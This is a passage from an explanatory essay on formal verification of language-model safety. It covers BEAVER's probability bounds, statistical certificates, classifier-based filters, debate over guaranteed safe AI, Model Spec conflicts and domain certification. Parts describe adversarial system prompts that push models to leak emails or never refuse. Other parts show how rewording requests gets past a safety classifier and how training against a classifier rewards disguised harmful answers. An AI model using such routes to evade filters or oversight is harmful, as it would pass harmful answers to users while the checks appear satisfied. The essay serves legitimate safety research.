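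A second experiment tested whether two small language models would reveal email addresses from a leaked collection of company emails. It used ten base prompts, each with 50 random prefixes that told the model to ignore privacy. Chaudhary and colleagues assessed each prompt with the verifier from *BEAVER* (2025). Its bounds for a single prompt are certain, so only the step from the sampled prompts to the distribution is statistical. On average, the probability of keeping the address private was between 39% and 90% for Llama-3.2 (3B) and between 52% and 76% for Qwen-3 (4B). The researchers conclude that Qwen-3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing an address under adversarial prompts.

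That average combines three addresses for which the upper bound on Qwen-3's privacy was 20.87% with seven for which it was 100%. With 50 samples, the statistical method adds a margin of 20.87 percentage points even if all 50 observations agree, so the verifier must have found that Qwen-3 would almost certainly reveal those three addresses after every sampled prefix. The same three had the same upper bound without the prefixes, so the 24% is no evidence that the adversarial prefixes made Qwen-3 leak more. The prefixes did expose leaks in Llama-3.2, because its upper bounds were all 100% without them and four were lower with them.

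When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one reply per prompt at the models' default settings, the interval for keeping the address private was 94% to 99% for both models. They explain that these samples reflect only the default way of choosing tokens, while the verifier covers all possible replies. A certificate therefore applies to one way of generating text as well as one distribution of prompts.

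### All prompts and most prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues defend statistical certificates by arguing that some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts. If so, "the model is safe on all prompts" is false, and a verifier could at most confirm this by finding a counterexample. A single counterexample doesn't distinguish a model that fails on one strange prompt from one that fails on one in ten requests, but a failure rate does.

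But the rate describes prompts drawn at random from D, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Suppose D gives equal weight to a million prompts, and the model helps with a crime in response to 5,000 of them. The violation rate is 0.5%, and a test of 300 prompts has about a 22% chance of finding no violation. If it finds none, the resulting upper bound of 1% is correct, but an attacker who finds one of the 5,000 prompts can send it every time, and if the model's reply doesn't vary, every attempt succeeds. The certificate gives no bound for prompts outside D.

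Adding known attacks to D makes the test harder but doesn't remove the assumption. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which derives certificates for models that oversee the safety of other models, allows D to contain adversarial prompts and multi-turn conversations. It still requires deployment prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and the model's weights, system prompt and method of choosing tokens to stay unchanged. Attackers change the distribution when they share a prompt that works, because it then appears far more often than it did in the test.

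## Can harmlessness be written as a condition on outputs?

The simplest way to specify harmlessness is to forbid particular answers to particular prompts. Let F be a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a prompt and an answer, and suppose for now that the model always gives the same answer f(x) to the same prompt x. The specification is

for all x: (x, f(x)) ∉ F.

The precondition allows every prompt. The postcondition applies to the prompt and the answer together, because "Yes, that's safe" is a good answer to a question about drinking boiled water but may be a dangerous one to a question about mixing two medicines.

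This is an ordinary input-output specification, and it is very expressive because any rule that judges each exchange by its text alone corresponds to some set F. Once somebody has written F down, a program can check whether a given pair is in it, but deciding which pairs to include is hard. The BEAVER paper accepts that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so in practice F has to come from a substitute, such as a pattern, a trained classifier or a document in plain English.

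A model that refuses every request also satisfies the specification, as long as F contains no refusals. Developers therefore need a separate requirement that answers be useful, and usefulness is no easier to define than harmlessness.

### Patterns

A pattern rule forbids any answer that contains certain text, such as a 16-digit card number or the name of a nerve agent. If a verifier proves that a model satisfies the rule, no prompt can make the model produce matching text. For card numbers this is close to what people want, because the text is itself the secret, although a model could still spell out the digits as words. The proof is much less useful for weapons, because the rule would allow instructions that call the nerve agent "the product" and would block a history lesson that names it.

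Gaps between a formal condition and actual harm matter more once a developer trains a model to satisfy the condition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) warns that a proxy for harm may agree with people's judgements in normal situations but diverge from them when it becomes a target for optimisation. For example, training a model until its outputs never match a forbidden pattern rewards any change that removes the matches, whether the model refuses the request or writes "the product" in place of a term the pattern would catch.

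### Classifiers and judges

A classifier trained on labelled examples can define F instead. It scores each prompt-answer pair, and F contains every pair whose score exceeds a threshold. In principle, a verifier can treat the model and the classifier as one large network, much as the cGAN benchmark adds a second network to estimate distance.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for specifications in which the top level is a logical formula but a neural network supplies the meaning of a word such as "harm". They also consider using a language model as a judge that reads written rules and decides whether an answer complies. They rate specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide, and give the formula with a neural component a 4 and the judge a 2.

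In both cases, a proof shows that the classifier or judge never flags the model's answers. Whether those answers are harmless depends on which harmful answers the classifier or judge misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot drafts a million answers, of which 10,000 are harmful. The classifier flags 98% of the harmful drafts and 1% of the harmless ones, and the chatbot replaces each flagged draft with a fixed refusal.

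| | Harmful drafts | Harmless drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so the chatbot refuses | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| Not flagged, so the chatbot sends the draft | 200 | 980,100 |

The developer can now prove the specification for every possible prompt in a couple of lines. If the classifier passes the draft, the chatbot sends it. If the classifier flags the draft, the chatbot sends the refusal, and the developer has checked that the classifier always passes the refusal. The certificate holds regardless of which prompts arrive. Yet 200 people receive harmful answers, and 9,900 receive a refusal instead of a harmless answer.

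The 98% is the classifier's detection rate, not a property of the certified system. The classifier missed every harmful answer that the chatbot still sends, so its detection rate on those answers is zero. The figure of 200 also assumes that nobody is trying to get past the filter. If each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 rewordings succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

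Retraining the model against the classifier could be worse than filtering. If retraining turns 90% of the 9,800 flagged harmful answers into refusals and rewords the rest until they pass the classifier, the chatbot gets the same certificate but sends 200 + 980 = 1,180 harmful answers.

A better classifier would miss less, but there may be no correct set of labels for it to match. Dalrymple and colleagues describe harm as a vague term and say that people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. They also point out that when researchers try to learn people's preferences as a reward function, which scores outcomes, most kinds of data fit several different functions, no matter how much is collected.

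### Published rules of behaviour

AI companies also publish documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Rules in these documents often pair a precondition with a postcondition. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) splits the Model Spec of August 2026 into 405 such rules. In one rule, the precondition is that the user has asked for a change to a piece of text, and the postcondition is that the model leaves everything else in the text alone. But the conditions are English sentences, which a verifier for neural networks can't evaluate.

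Xie and colleagues argue that translating the rules into logic loses meaning, because formal languages flatten the differences between "must", "should" and "may", and between defaults and exceptions. A proof would then apply only to the translation. If a language model judged each answer against the English text instead, a proof would apply only to that model's judgments, which could differ from what the rules mean, just as any classifier's output can differ from the property it is meant to detect.

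The rules also have to be consistent. If two of them apply to the same prompt and no answer satisfies both, no model can meet the specification, so a sound verifier can never certify one.

To search for such conflicts, Xie and colleagues grouped the rules by topic and by authority level, because the Model Spec already ranks the levels and so settles conflicts between them. They gave each of the 32 groups to Claude Opus 5 five times. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which two rules apply, explain why no answer satisfies both, and show that the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict. The model reported 13 candidates, and two reviewers confirmed five. Without requiring this evidence, they got 221 candidates from the same groups and could confirm only three. The researchers sent the five conflicts to the Model Spec's developers, who responded positively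 and began discussing them.

In one of the five, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" that another program will process automatically. One rule requires the translation without comment, and another requires the model to point out false premises. In another, a user asks for a fictional monologue in favour of legal slavery. A rule on human rights violations requires the model to state clearly that such violations are wrong, while a rule on creative writing bars it from imposing a point of view. A further conflict would arise if a local law required the model to omit something and banned it from mentioning the omission, because the Model Spec requires openness about legal omissions.

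The case closest to everyday harm is less convincing. A user describes conduct that puts her child at risk and asks, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." Xie and colleagues see a conflict between a rule against flattery and a rule that the model may be polite to avoid worsening worries about self-image. But "may" only gives permission, so a model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule. By their own definition, rules conflict only when no answer satisfies both, so these two don't. The example shows how much can depend on a small word like "may", which they expect a translation to lose.

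The language model that Xie and colleagues call a verifier is neither sound nor complete. Eight of its 13 reports were wrong, and nobody knows how many conflicts it missed. Even if it had found every conflict, a consistent set of rules could still forbid the wrong things.

### Harm that isn't in the text

A pattern or a classifier is applied only to the text of an exchange, while the harm happens later and to a particular person. A list of household cleaners that give off poisonous gas when mixed protects most readers, but it could help one who wants to hurt someone. If both kinds of reader send the same prompt, they get the same answer. That prompt-answer pair is either in F or not, so no choice of F is right for both readers.

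F could instead reflect the average effect. Let p(u | x) be the probability that a person who sends prompt x is in circumstances u, and let h(x, y, u) be the harm that answer y does in those circumstances, with benefits counting as negative harm. F then contains every pair for which

Σᵤ p(u | x) h(x, y, u) > τ,

where τ is the highest expected harm that people are willing to accept. This is still a set of pairs, so even harm that depends on the reader can fit the form of an input-output specification, at least on average. But p and h describe people and the world, and somebody has to supply them. They can also change. If word gets round that an innocent-looking prompt produces useful instructions for a crime, different people start sending it. The pair may then belong in F even though its text is the same as before, and a certificate based on the old F is out of date.

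A set F of forbidden input-output pairs can't express the requirement that a model not give a collection of harmless answers that together are dangerous. Suppose a dangerous procedure has three parts, each harmless and widely taught, and a model must not explain all three. A model that explains only one part is acceptable, whichever part it is, so F can't forbid any of the three explanations. F therefore also permits a model that gives all three.

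If the three questions come in one conversation, the last prompt includes the earlier exchanges, and F can forbid the final answer. This doesn't work if the person asks each question in a separate conversation. A condition on several runs taken together could cover that case, but not the case where someone asks three different companies' models one question each.

### Adding a model of the world

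Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people often care more about the outcomes of an output than about the output itself. They propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. A world model mathematically describes the consequences of each output, so it would supply quantities like p and h. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

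Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claimed in *Provably safe systems* that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes the aim as making harm impossible under the laws of physics. People would write a specification, a powerful AI would write software and a proof that the software meets it, and a program of about 350 lines would check the proof.

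Tegmark's demonstration uses a network that learned to add binary numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm from the network as Python code, and a verification tool proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. This shows that it is possible to prove something about what a network has learned. But addition has an exact definition, and the demonstration does not show how to find one for harm.

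Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people spend that time asking directly what could go wrong. He mentions a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also argues that models with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools, but that objection is about scale and would apply even to a perfect specification.

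Andrew Dickson makes a similar case in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which carried a rover to Mars. Engineers obtained a guarantee that its software would run correctly, but this guarantee didn't cover the physical process of landing or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson concludes that proofs will only ever apply to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. Even a good model would need detailed data about the current state of the world to start from. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence from within the group behind the proposal, quotes and answers Dickson's essay.

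Both critics' worry appeared earlier in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's fear that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. That seems a minor concern for language models. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the gaps in current physics don't appear to matter for today's AI systems. A chatbot's developers lack a theory of what readers will do with its answers, and physics won't provide one.

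### Do the replies work?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* grants that no model is exact but argues that exactness isn't necessary. A world model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the temperature does stay below 50, a proof that relies on this bound is valid, just as interval arithmetic can be loose and still sound. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people the same way. The world model would contain a set of ways a person might behave, and the verifier would have to check the specification for every one.

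This could work well for a machine with known limits, but it's hard to see how it would work for people reading a chatbot's answers. If the set includes a reader who wants to poison someone, the list of cleaners fails the specification, along with many other useful answers. Leaving that reader out makes the model unsound, because such people exist. A commenter on the defence asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which seems to me to be the same difficulty in the defence's own terms.

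Bounds on probability are more promising, because they can allow for a few malicious readers without assuming that every reader is malicious. Dickson accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the approach requires only a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure. His reply fairly describes the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which explicitly accepts such bounds. Dickson's charge fits Tegmark's talk better, since Tegmark talks about making harm impossible, although he also suggests that the law should demand at least a quantitative bound.

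A bound on real-world failures has to include the chance that the world model is wrong. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, this chance is at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a proof covering 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. An engineer might estimate ε for a motor by running it many times under the conditions in which people will use it. It isn't clear what experiment would give a trustworthy estimate of ε for the effects of advice on strangers' lives, especially if some of those strangers are looking for the model's mistakes.

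The defence also recommends a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious system when they differ. This makes sense for a robot with sensors, but a chatbot's developer usually doesn't find out what a reader did with an answer, so there may be no outcome to compare with the prediction.

Dalrymple and colleagues give another argument that good world models are possible. Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. An AI could do this only if the world were predictable enough, and then people should be able to model it accurately too. This may be right about those scenarios, but a chatbot can give someone dangerous advice without any plan. A proof also has to cover every route to harm, whereas an attacker has to predict only one.

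Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This partly answers Hatfield-Dodds, because moving a problem to where others can examine it is some progress. Making the assumptions explicit helps most when someone can test them.

### Narrower specifications

In Dalrymple and colleagues' version of the DNA example, a machine provably cannot make certain pathogens. This needs a list of sequences rather than a theory of the human body, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection about microbiology doesn't apply. But a proof would no longer show that everything the machine makes is safe, because the specification, like other pattern rules, would miss anything not on the list.

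Some of their other examples are much closer to a formal specification than others. For software that translates programs between languages, they require the original and translated programs to be equivalent, which has a mathematical definition in at least the simpler cases. For a medical assistant, they ask for precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations, and the world model includes "a model of the human body", which nobody could give to a verifier.

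They also suggest conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A pharmacy could have its pharmacists write a table of approved answers to a few hundred questions, then require its chatbot to reply only with those answers and refer all other questions to a person. A company could put similar limits on an agent's tool calls. A program can easily check that the chatbot keeps to the table, and the pharmacists who wrote it judge what is harmful. But the chatbot couldn't answer questions the pharmacists hadn't thought of, which are mostly what people want language models for.

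## How can a specification cover text that is sampled token by token?

The conditions in the previous section apply to complete answers, but a single run of a language model produces only the probabilities of the next token. A verifier that examines one run can therefore prove something only about that token. Even if it proved that the first token is "Sure" with a probability below 1% for every prompt in some region, the model could still begin with "I shouldn't really tell you this, but" and then give the instructions that would have followed "Sure".

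*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains why certificates designed for classifiers don't carry over to text. Changing one token changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it. Classifier certificates also treat any output except the expected one as a failure, but a sentence can usually start in many acceptable ways.

A verifier could instead check every step. The region would contain every prompt followed by every possible partial reply, and the postcondition would require that the probability of the next token completing a violation is at most δ. The probability of a violation somewhere in L tokens would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴸ. If δ is 1%, this bound is 27.5% for 32 tokens and over 99% for 500 tokens, so δ has to be tiny. The region would also be far larger than the set of prompts, and most of it would consist of partial replies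 that the model almost never writes.

δ also can't just be zero. The model computes its probabilities with exponentials, which are always positive, so in exact arithmetic every possible reply to every prompt has some chance of appearing. A single violating reply therefore makes "no reply violates the property" false, unless the program that picks the tokens discards the unlikely ones first. It makes more sense to consider the total probability of the violating replies.

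### The probability of a whole reply

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible replies of 32 tokens. The probability of any one of them is easy to compute. For a prompt p and a reply s made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is the product

μₚ(s) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

where each factor comes from one run of the model. If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the reply has probability 0.18.

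Let Φ be an oracle for complete replies. The probability that the model's reply satisfies Φ is

P(p) = Σₛ μₚ(s) · 1[s satisfies Φ],

where the bracket equals 1 for satisfying replies and 0 for all others. A specification can now require P(p) ≥ τ for a chosen threshold τ. It covers whole replies, but its input region has shrunk to a single prompt.

Models that refuse the same requests can still differ in how likely they are to give a harmful reply. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) studied four models that all refused a set of harmful requests when the program always picked the most likely token. They found that the models' estimated probabilities of a harmful reply differed by two orders of magnitude.

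### How BEAVER bounds this probability

A verifier can't add up 10¹⁶⁰ terms, but most of them are so small that it can bound the sum without them. The verifier in *BEAVER* does this by storing the replies it has explored in a token trie, a tree in which each branch adds one token. The root is the empty reply, and each node records the probability that the model's reply starts with the tokens on the path to it. The leaves, where the branches end, form the frontier. Each leaf is a complete reply that satisfies the oracle, a complete reply that violates it, or a reply that is still unresolved.

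The bounds come directly from the frontier:

- The lower bound on P(p) is the total probability of the satisfying leaves.
- The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the violating leaves.

The gap between the two bounds is the total probability of the unresolved leaves, because any of these might satisfy the oracle. Both bounds are correct after every step, so the verifier can stop at any time.

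At each step, the verifier takes the unresolved leaf with the highest probability. If the leaf is a partial reply, one run of the model adds a branch for every possible next token. If it is a complete reply, the oracle labels it without running the model. The process stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε.

Suppose a prompt asks for a customer's email address, and a reply violates the oracle if it contains the address. For simplicity, treat the address as one token and let ε be 0.1.

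| Step | Leaf selected | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty reply (1.00) | "Sorry" 0.72, the address 0.22, all other tokens 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" (0.72) | ends here 0.70, continues 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "Sorry", complete (0.70) | satisfies | 0.70 | 1 |
| 4 | the address (0.22) | ends here 0.20, continues 0.02 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 5 | the address, complete (0.20) | violates | 0.70 | 0.80 |

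After three runs of the model, the satisfying reply has a probability of 0.70, the violating one has 0.20, and 0.10 is unresolved. The total probability of satisfying replies is therefore between 0.70 and 0.80. If the threshold τ is 0.9, the verifier certifies the prompt as risky because the upper bound is below τ. It would certify the prompt as safe if the lower bound reached τ, and label it open if τ lay between the bounds.

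No later token can remove the address from the reply, so the verifier could have labelled that branch as violating at step 4 without another run. This would also have lowered the upper bound to 0.78, because the replies that continue after the address, which have probability 0.02, are violations too. The shortcut is valid only for oracles whose violations can't be undone by later tokens. If an oracle allows a reply to quote a dangerous claim in order to refute it, the verifier has to wait until the reply ends.

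Expanding the most probable leaf first takes the fewest runs to reach a given tolerance. A partial reply is always at least as probable as its continuations, so any verifier that explores the tree this way must expand every partial reply with a probability above ε, and this rule expands only those. The probabilities of all partial replies of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can exceed 0.001. For 32 tokens, this means fewer than 32,000 runs.

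But reaching the tolerance doesn't guarantee a useful answer, because a huge number of tiny leaves can still hold most of the probability. Other rules can also settle more prompts given more time. In one test, the standard rule certified 54 prompts as safe, averaging 1,131 runs each, while a rule that favoured branches where it had already found violations certified 73, averaging 1,472.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes an earlier tool, LLMChecker, that also explores a tree of likely tokens. At each step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has k tokens, and sends the rest to a single unexplored state. If α is 0.9, the explored part after 32 tokens may contain as little as 0.9³², or about 3%, of the probability, and even less if the limit k applies. Finding no biased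 text in that part therefore doesn't show that the model rarely produces any. BEAVER also discards unlikely tokens to save memory, but it adds their probability to the upper bound, so the bounds remain correct for the full model.

### What BEAVER found

The *BEAVER* experiments cover five open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. There were three tasks:

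- In the privacy task, the prompt lists five people's email addresses and asks for a sixth person's. A reply of up to 16 tokens violates the oracle if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the leaked emails of the company Enron.
- In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels as insecure. A reply of up to 32 tokens violates the oracle if it matches any of 64 rules for insecure code.
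- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence, again in up to 32 tokens. A classifier called Detoxify scores the reply after each token, and a score of 0.5 or more at any point is a violation.

The researchers combined each request with many adversarial system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message), such as an order to play a character who never refuses. For each task, they drew 300 of these combinations at random and set τ to 0.9. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts.

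| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model that does well on one task may do badly on another. Qwen3-4B has by far the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, but on code it is close to Gemma-3-12B. The definition of "safe" is also lenient, since it requires only that at least 90% of replies satisfy the oracle. A prompt that makes a model leak an address in one reply out of 12 therefore counts as safe.

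The verifier left 6% of the privacy checks unresolved, compared with 46% of the code checks. An email address has few plausible wordings, so the privacy checks needed an average of 19 runs, while the code checks needed 1,139. A code or toxicity check took about two minutes.

The researchers compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws replies at random and adds the probability of each new reply to the appropriate bound. Across the five models, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many risky prompts for code and 7.6 times as many for toxicity, with fewer runs. On privacy, the two verifiers gave nearly the same results, but random sampling needed 13 times as many runs because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

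This baseline requires bounds that are certain, so it needs far more samples than an ordinary statistical test. On toxicity, Gemma-3-12B's upper bound averages 0.317, so on average at least 68% of its replies to a prompt are toxic. If 68% of the replies to a particular prompt are toxic, a sample of ten will include at least four toxic ones about 98% of the time. If the true rate were only 10%, this would happen about 1.3% of the time. Ten replies take at most 320 runs, while BEAVER used 595 on average. BEAVER's advantage is that it gives certainty, which is hard to get by sampling, rather than that it detects frequent violations in fewer runs.

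### Adversarial contexts and reasoning chains

The 300 prompts for each task are a random sample, so they also give lower bounds, with 95% confidence, on the share of risky prompts among all the combinations the researchers drew from. For privacy, the bound is at least 42% for every model. For code, it is at least 27% for every model and about 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. For toxicity, it ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. The calculation counts open prompts as not risky, so the true shares may be higher.

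As with the Lumos certificates, these percentages apply only to the prompts that the researchers constructed. All 10,000 privacy prompts use the same character, a database assistant, with different combinations of 20 extra instructions. The privacy oracle also can't distinguish a memorised address from a guessed one, because many work addresses follow a pattern that a model could infer from the other five in the prompt.

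*BEAVER* also tests reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. People sometimes judge whether such a model is safe by reading the chain, assuming the answer will be consistent with it. The researchers sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task from two models, then used the verifier to bound the answers that could come after each chain.

On toxicity, risky answers followed only 5.8% and 3.0% of the chains in which the model decided to refuse. On code, the verifier certified the answer as risky for 22% and 49% of the chains whose draft code had passed the oracle. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line, and the model then wrote that line in its answer. Reading the chain would still have missed the problem, but these cases don't show a model deciding on secure code and then writing something else.

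Refusals were also hard to certify as safe. Of the 301 refusing chains from one model, only one led to an answer certified as safe. A model can word a refusal in so many ways that the probability of each wording falls below the tolerance, and the verifier does not add these probabilities together.

### Length, temperature and other limits

Wording becomes a much bigger problem in longer replies. Suppose a very predictable model gives the most likely next token a probability of 0.98 at every step. Its most likely 32-token reply then has a probability of about 0.52, but its most likely 500-token reply has only 0.00004. With a tolerance of 0.001, the verifier would stop before it reached the end of any 500-token reply. Unless it found a permanent violation early, the bounds would still be 0 and 1. Lowering the tolerance, ε, takes many more runs. For Qwen3-4B on code, reducing ε from 0.01 to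 0.0001 cut open prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126.

The 16-token and 32-token limits are long enough for an email address or the next line of a program, but far too short for a paragraph of advice or most chains of reasoning. When a reply reaches the limit, the verifier treats it as complete, so the certificate doesn't cover anything the model would have written after that point.

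The results also depend on how the program picks tokens. The main experiments use temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly. When the researchers made Qwen3-4B always pick the likeliest token, its results on code changed from 103 risky, 53 safe and 144 open prompts to 85 risky, 215 safe and none open. Most of the change was towards safety, but a certificate from one setting can be badly wrong for another. For example, a prompt might have 20 harmless replies, each starting with a different token of probability 4.6%, and one harmful reply starting with a token of probability 8%. At temperature 1, the model gives a harmless reply 92% of the time, so the prompt is safe, but a program that always picks the likeliest token gives the harmful reply every time.

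The verifier needs the model's probabilities for the next token, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company offers only as an online service. Its certificates can also be wrong if the oracle is wrong, as with any certificate based on a pattern or a classifier.

The bounds are deterministic in that they involve no random sampling, but the probabilities the software returned varied slightly from run to run. Two identical runs put between three and six of the 300 prompts in different categories. Like rounding errors in ordinary verifiers, this variation affects prompts close to a threshold.

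### A bound on one side only

The method of Nazeri and colleagues, which BEAVER describes as its closest predecessor, also searches a tree of possible replies to one prompt, but it looks only for harmful replies. The total probability of those it finds is a lower bound on the probability of harm, and so gives an upper bound on P(p). With only an upper bound, the method can show that a model is unsafe but cannot show that it is safe.

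To find rare harmful replies quickly, the search uses the model's internal values. The researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt, average the internal values for each group, and take the difference between the averages as the harmful direction. The search then prefers partial replies that are probable and whose internal values are close to this direction. This heuristic may point the wrong way, but that can't make the bound false, because the search counts only replies that the oracle has labelled harmful. The method requires an oracle whose violations are permanent, meaning that once a partial reply is labelled harmful, every continuation of it is too.

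In the experiments, replies could have up to 128 tokens, and each method could generate about 1,000 tokens in total. Random sampling found no harmful replies, so its lower bound was always zero. The guided search found some in nearly every setting, with lower bounds between about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

These results show that harm is possible, but the smallest lower bounds have no practical meaning. If the probability of a harmful reply were 4 × 10⁻³⁴, a model writing a billion replies a second would be expected to take millions of times the age of the universe to produce one. The true probability could be much higher, and sampling did little to rule that out. In one setting, the guided search gave a lower bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the upper bound from about a dozen sampled replies was 26%.

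*BEAVER* reimplemented this method and ran it on 50 prompts per task for two models, allowing it as many runs as BEAVER had used. For toxicity, the reimplemented method certified 6 prompts as risky for one model and 20 for the other, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. The comparison somewhat favours BEAVER because a prompt counts as risky only if violations exceed 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harms.

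*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) obtains the same kind of bound on the risk that a model reproduces text from its training data. Its beam search keeps a limited number of likely continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of those that nearly match the original. The bound is always valid but can be zero, because the search may discard every matching continuation before completing it.

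### A bound for every prompt

All of these methods start from a fixed prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, fix the reply instead. Their aim is to keep a chatbot on its subject, for example to stop people from using a medical assistant to get help with tax fraud. Let F be a set of forbidden replies, and let M(y | x) be the probability that the system gives reply y to prompt x. Their domain certificate is the statement

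for all x, for all y in F: M(y | x) ≤ ε.

The precondition allows every possible prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. To obtain such a bound, Emde and colleagues add a guide model, a small language model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The system, which they call VALID, works as follows:

1. The main model L writes a reply y with N tokens.
2. The system computes L(y | x), the probability of this reply under the main model, and G(y), its probability under the guide.
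3. If L(y | x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ times G(y), where k is a fixed constant, the system sends the reply.
4. Otherwise it tries again, and after T failed attempts it declines to answer.

Any reply that passes the check had a probability of at most 2ᵏᴺ G(y) on each attempt, and the system never sends a reply that fails. With at most T attempts, this gives

M(y | x) ≤ T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y), for every prompt x.

The guide never reads the prompt, so the prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, and no attack can raise the bound.

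For a 20-token reply with k = 4 and T = 1, the bound is 2⁸⁰ × G(y). If the reply is off the subject, the guide might give its tokens an average probability of 1/64, so G(y) is 2⁻¹²⁰ and the bound is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If the reply is on the subject and the guide gives its tokens an average probability of 1/8, the bound is 2²⁰, which doesn't restrict the reply because it is greater than 1.

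Emde and colleagues tested the system on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. With k set so that the system rejected 10% of acceptable replies, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-subject replies in their test data. Stricter certificates made the system less useful. On a medical benchmark, the score was 73.4% for the main model alone, 66.7% for the system with ε = 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% with ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

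However, the certificate limits the probability of each forbidden reply separately, not the probability of getting any forbidden reply. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, a system could give a forbidden reply every time and still satisfy the certificate if it spread the probability evenly over at least ten billion wordings. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds for all forbidden replies is intractable, so they certify only a finite set of examples.

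They suggest setting ε to about 10⁻⁹ for a system that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. Such a system handles about 315 million requests a year, so the certificate would allow up to about 0.3 violations a year for a single forbidden reply, but up to 315 if there are 1,000 forbidden replies.

For replies of a fixed length N, the sum is at most T · 2ᵏᴺ times the probability that the guide, without any prompt, writes a forbidden reply of that length. But in the 20-token example, this probability would have to be below 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴, for the total bound to fall below 1, and no realistic number of samples from the guide could establish that.

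Because the guide ignores the prompt, it also can't judge whether an answer fits the question. It gives "Once a year" the same score whether the question is how often to file a tax return or how often to shower. A small guide may also be unable to tell a correct sentence from a similar one that means the opposite. Emde and colleagues accept that their method probably can't align a model and can only "shush" it. The method could keep a medical assistant from discussing tax fraud, but it couldn't guarantee safe medical advice.

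### Many prompts and long replies together

The table shows what each kind of guarantee covers.

| Guarantee | Prompts | Replies | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run verification | every input in a region | the next token only | the output of one run |
| BEAVER | one | all, up to 16 or 32 tokens in the tests | the probability of satisfying the oracle, from both sides |
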